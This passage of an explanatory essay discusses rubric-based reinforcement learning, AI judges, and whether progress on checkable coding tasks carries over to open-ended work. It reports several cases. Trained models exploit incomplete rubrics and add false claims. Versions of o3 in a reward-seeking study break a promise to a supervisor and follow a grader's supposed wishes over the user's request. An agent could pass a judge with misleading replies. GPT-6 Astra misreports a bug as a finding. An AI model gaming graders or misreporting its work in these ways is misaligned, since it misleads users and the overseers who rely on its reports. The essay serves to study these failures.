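A judge makes an error when it gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. An incomplete rubric is a different problem that a better judge won't fix, because a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a high score to a bad answer, such as the sarcastic reply about the kettle.

Mahmoud and colleagues found clear signs of this in the medical model trained with the strong judge. They had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

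These were the average changes on a seven-point scale when the panel had no rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model had learned to put more into its answers, including more false claims. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to getting facts right or leaving things out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

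The preference for the original model came from AI judges, not doctors, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. But a bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because the panel chose the shorter answers. The strong judge also reduced the loss in overall quality, by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

This finding makes the 31% gain on HealthBench in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and about 76% of the weight in those rubrics is for including something in the answer. The medical model's HealthBench score rose throughout training with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric. A higher HealthBench score is therefore not enough to show that a doctor or patient would find the answers better overall.

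### Changing the rubric during training

One remedy is to keep changing which criteria count, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same few. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all attempts at a question within a step on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics.

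The complaint rubric shows how this could help. With the full rubric, the forbidden promise always beats the careful reply by 10 points to 9. Now suppose that training randomly leaves out one of the four criteria:

| Criterion left out | Reply with the promise | Careful reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund (5) | 5/9 | 4/9 | Promise |
| Timing of the payment (3) | 7/11 | 9/11 | Careful |
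| Apology (2) | 8/12 | 9/12 | Careful |
| No forbidden promise (−4) | 10/10 | 5/10 | Promise |

Attempts that make the promise now win only half the time. If half the attempts in each group made it, the pushes towards and away from the promise would cancel out on average. The model would no longer get a steady push towards making the promise, though it wouldn't learn to avoid it either.

Yang and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check progress every 20 steps. With a fixed rubric, the scores from both judges rose at first, but then Claude's fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Researchers had already found the same rise and fall when training on reward models.

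These are Claude's scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria (dropout) slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The two methods' best scores were close, and in both subjects the fixed rubric's best score was higher than the late average with dropout. A developer who knew when to stop could therefore do better with the fixed rubric than by training too long with dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't check regularly with a better judge.

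Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training that uses fewer resources. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training improved the model, its answers with and without the rubric became more alike. When this progress stalled or reversed, the panel's score had usually stopped improving too. The signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs, but it has had little testing outside this study.

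### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before the model finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one AI to write bad answers that met every criterion in a rubric. A separate judge confirmed that each answer was bad. Another AI then revised the rubric so that the answer would lose points, and this repeated for up to seven rounds.

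For example, if a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the extra claim.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that an AI wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the AI described possible weaknesses instead of writing out actual bad answers.

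Training three small models with the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin over the best rival method. On one test, which adjusts for answer length, the repaired rubrics raised a model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. An AI judge scored these tests too, so they don't show how people would rate the answers.

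This method wouldn't fix how the complaint rubric scores the forbidden promise. It is designed to find bad answers that get full marks, and the reply with the promise gets only 10/14. The rubric already lists the promise as bad but gives it too little weight, so somebody would still have to decide how serious it is.

### Adding criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) started training with a single criterion and gradually added more. For fiction, they added one every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

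They chose 100 steps based on runs that trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character. The score for that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. A model can evidently learn something useful from a single criterion if training switches to another soon enough.

They also replaced scores with comparisons. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. The frozen copy could judge stories better than it could write them, so the method worked without a stronger judge.

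Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than most of these studies have, because the annotators were people and had no part in the training. But they didn't compare the new method with training on a fixed rubric, so the evidence for that comparison comes from AI judges. On one fiction benchmark, the model trained with the new method beat the original 73.9% of the time, while the model trained on a fixed rubric beat it 57.5% of the time.

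It also raised scores on HealthBench by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. A version that scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers raised them by 13.4%. In fiction, dropping the comparisons hurt results much more. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can check fairly directly whether a medical answer lists a treatment's side effects, while a story's plot is easier to judge next to another story. Similarly, a company might score each complaint reply on whether it states the right refund, but compare replies to judge their tone.

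The comparisons add up quickly. Eight answers make 28 pairs for each criterion, or 364 pairs per question with a 13-criterion rubric.

Motwani and colleagues also tried a form of rubric dropout. It raised the win rate against the original model from 57.5% to 65.7% on the same fiction benchmark, but on another writing benchmark the win rate fell from 61.1% to 55.4%. Dropout may therefore help less in fiction than it did in medicine and science.

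### Training that shifts models towards the grader's wishes

A model can exploit one flaw in a judge without having a general tendency to please judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies the general tendency, called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes a grader will reward, even if the user or developer wants something else. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the request suggested that a grader wanted even numbers, and the model answered 4.

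Graders usually reward what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model looks just like one that does what its developer intends. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents claiming that graders reward finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that claimed the reverse.

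Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish the job. The researchers tried this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved earlier and later in one training run. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke its promise:

| What the documents claimed graders reward | Earlier version | Later version |
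|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Before it saw any documents, it had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about honesty changed its behaviour much more than the ones about finishing the task did.

In tests of coding style, too, later versions of o3 tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did, though the size of the change varied between tasks. The change was much smaller when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

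None of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The figures come from one training run, and the documents may have influenced the models in ways other than changing their beliefs. The study didn't compare training on tests with training on rubrics, so it can't show which makes reward-seeking more likely.

Reward-seeking could still do more damage where there is no test. To pass τ-bench's database check, an agent has to pay the refund, even if it only seeks reward. If an AI judge reads only the conversation, the agent can pass by writing a reply that looks right. Penalising it for misleading replies the judge catches may not help much, because it could learn what the judge catches without becoming more honest with customers.

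## Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Some of it does, but probably less than training on the other work directly would achieve.

The pessimistic argument is that developers can automatically score millions of attempts at coding tasks, but can't do the same for complaints or campaigns. If most recent progress comes from this kind of training, agents should keep improving faster in software and mathematics, while customer service benefits only from whatever carries over. Wei's verifier's law predicts the same pattern. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the contrast between rapid gains in mathematics and code and limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

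People who expect progress to carry over make two arguments, and either could be right without the other. The first is that useful skills aren't tied to a subject, so an agent that has learned to read a whole specification and check its own work should also handle refunds better. Surge AI's researchers saw such habits in their October 2026 training run, but they tested the model only on other coding work. The second is that training doesn't need a test, because an imperfect reward model or rubric may be good enough.

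### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers usually train models on mathematics with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model. If the two kinds of training have different effects, the cause could be the prompts or the reward. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

Yin and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, and gave it 5,000 prompts in each training run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and technology), or open-ended chat requests. The verifier compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. The reward model, which other researchers had trained on preferences, scored the whole response without a reference answer. The chat requests had no correct answers, so only the reward model could score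 responses to them.

They then tested each model on mathematics problems (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's replies with another model's). These are the scores, in per cent:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
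| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training was almost as good for mathematics as mathematics training, with a score of 79.2% compared with 79.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500. But it was far better for conversation, with a score of 61.2% compared with 29.9%.

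Most of that 31-point gap depends on the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the mathematics problems added only 4.4 points. Then replacing those problems with chat requests added another 26.9. On the web questions, though, changing the reward alone made a difference of 12.7 points.

A verifier gives a clear answer and a rambling one the same reward if both end in the right number. A reward model can score the clear one higher, but answers to a competition problem don't differ much in ways that matter to a reader. To learn tact, a model needs a reward that depends on tact, and it needs to train on requests where tact matters, such as a customer's complaint about a kettle.

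The large improvement in mathematics from chat training is more surprising. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on preferences may also have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, training may mostly have brought out abilities the original model already had. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised its programming score from 58.5% to 83.5%, and using 5,000 didn't raise it further. A model is unlikely to learn much programming from 1,000 chats. We may therefore learn little from these results about the new skills that frontier coding agents acquire in much longer training.

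Both optimistic arguments get some support. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score nearly half as much as chat training did, so some of the benefit carried over. But part of that gain may have come from the original model learning to give a complete answer at all, which a modern customer service agent can already do. More checkable training also didn't seem to help. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions and scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

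The evidence better supports the argument that other rewards can be good enough. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, all scored by the reward model, reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. A developer doesn't have to give up much performance on one to do well on the other, although the order of training can matter. When Yin and colleagues then trained the chat model on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

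The conversation scores come from an AI judge, which may favor some of the same qualities in answers as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, chat training still beat mathematics training, but by 13 points rather than 31. Chat training also did better on a second conversation test that adjusted for length and formatting, and in a model with 8 billion parameters. But no people read the answers, and models trained on rubrics have scored higher while their answers got worse.

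The models also gave single replies without using tools. An agent that handles a refund has to ask questions, look up records and recover from mistakes over many steps. *Where and What to Reward* doesn't test whether those abilities carry over from code to customer service.

### Progress on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures progress on whole projects, most of which have no automatic test. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

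An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to complete the whole project. People then compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest published results, from July 2026:

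| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Stronger models have come out since, and the best would probably score higher.

A sixfold increase in under nine months is hard to explain if AI barely improves without a test. But the starting point was very low, and some of the increase must come from changes other than the models themselves. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, better software and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

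The projects that agents fail don't fit the pessimistic view neatly either. The Center for AI Safety reports that models still can't transcribe music but can finish some digital art in minutes. Yet a transcription is fairly easy to check by playing it alongside the recording, while people often disagree about art.

Many of the projects also require an agent to look closely at images and operate professional design software. In its talk, Scale AI reports that 70% to 80% of agents' failures on Visual ToolBench, a test that combines images and tools, came from misreading images rather than poor reasoning. An agent might fail to design a ring because it can't see the ring's faults, even if a jeweller could check the design in a minute.

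The index provides little evidence about how well agents handle angry customers or run profitable campaigns. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the projects in the index and in GDPval as well defined and fairly self-contained. Agents could do much better on both benchmarks and still struggle with jobs where the client keeps changing the instructions.

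### Clearly defined and open-ended work in the same office

Comparing different tasks from one workplace helps answer this question. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards used for employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

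The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. For example, Fable had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

Even a well-defined task can require judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

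This pattern supports the pessimistic view, but a clearly defined task doesn't necessarily have an automatic test. It may simply be easier to understand. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable could usually do it, so the average leaves out some work that AI already does well.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November follow-up by Hong (2026), found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

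### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

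If ease of checking were the main explanation, you might expect agents to do better on serving code than on watching training runs. An engineer can run serving code, measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's. It is harder to be sure that an agent watching a training run hasn't missed anything.

A defender of verifier's law could reply that serving code is harder to check than it looks, because some faults appear only on expensive hardware with thousands of users. That may be true, but the theory can explain any result if we decide how checkable a task is only after seeing how well AI does it.

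There are more ordinary explanations. Writing fast, reliable serving code may just be harder than noticing that a training run has gone wrong. The tasks may also differ in length, and researchers choose which ones to give an agent.

The estimates could also be misleading. If serving code crashes, everyone knows that the agent failed, but if an agent misses a subtle problem in a training run, the task may count as a success unless somebody later finds the problem. More failures are detected on easily checked tasks, which can make their measured success rates lower.

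The agents' estimated success rate has also risen on longer tasks, from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures like these with benchmark-based forecasts, using the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear pass or fail, even within computer science.

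That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison has problems. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from models' general scores, and some of the tasks researchers gave their agents may have been impossible. Still, the gap illustrates that a software job can include a lot of work that no test covers.

### Would coding be ahead without tests?

Coding agents have other advantages besides tests, including the enormous amount of public code on the web and discussions of how to fix it. But the amount of public text can't fully explain their advantage, because the web also contains an enormous amount of marketing and plenty of advice on how to write it. Text that comes with evidence of success may be especially useful, and the web rarely contains records of which advertisements made a profit.

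Code is also text, which suits language models. This could explain why agents are better at programming than at designing rings. It can't by itself explain any lead over handling complaints or writing research proposals, because those tasks are mostly text too.

AI developers also use coding agents all day, so they notice faults and have a strong reason to fix them. But they would also benefit from an agent with good research judgement. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement, and models did poorly at choosing between safety proposals in *TASTE*. Developers' own need for a product evidently isn't enough to make it good, though research judgement may lag because it is difficult, even for people.

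This may be changing. OpenAI's researchers looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but they said Codex had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Investment is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Companies spend more on coding agents partly because businesses will pay for them, which has nothing to do with tests. But they also spend more because the training works, and it works partly because there are tests. If coding agents improve after a company doubles its budget, both the money and the tests may have contributed.

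Some comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Train copies of a model on the same coding tasks, one with tests and one with an AI judge | The copy trained with tests writes much better code, according to blind reviewers |
| Public code | Compare common and rare programming languages, with equally good tests | Agents remain much worse in the rare languages after equal training |
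| Work that is text | Compare equally checkable tasks in text and in 3D design | Agents do much better on the text tasks |
| Developers' own use | Compare software AI developers use with software they never use, with similar tests and public code | Agents improve faster on the software that developers use |
| Investment | Give equal training budgets to coding and customer service | Most of coding's lead disappears |

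None of these comparisons is perfect. For example, the same budget may buy far more attempts in coding than in customer service, because coding attempts cost less to score.

A neater test is to compare two parts of the same customer conversation. Suppose a company trains an agent on refunds and rewards it only when the final database is correct. Experts grade the tone of its replies from before and after training, without knowing which are which. The customers, the budget and the medium are the same for both parts of the job. If the refunds become more accurate but the tone doesn't improve, the reward is the most likely reason. If both improve, some skill has carried over from handling refunds, which the database check covers, to tone, which it doesn't.

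### Is the lag real?

It is hard to measure how far AI lags in work that is hard to measure.

If agents improved equally at coding and at answering complaints, their coding could still appear to have improved more. Tests register each newly solved coding task, while random mistakes by the graders of complaint answers shrink the measured differences between agents.

An overgenerous AI judge can cause the opposite error. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on four older agents. People had accepted 3.3% of those agents' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Someone relying on the judge would have seen a more than fivefold improvement over the older agents, when people's acceptance rate had only about doubled.

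One of GPT-5.5's projects, which called for a bathroom design with realistic pictures, shows how this could happen. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. To notice the crude model, a judge has to open it in the right software, which agents still do badly. The judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order, so it was more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether their work was good enough.

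There is also more evidence about work that has tests than about work that doesn't. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI notes that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, even in technical work, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

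A fairer comparison would grade both kinds of work the same way. Without seeing test results, experts could compare an old model's code with a new model's, and do the same for the two models' replies to customer complaints. If experts in both fields agreed about equally often, noise in the grading couldn't easily explain a much larger improvement in code. Coding's lead might well be smaller on this measure, since METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed their tests.
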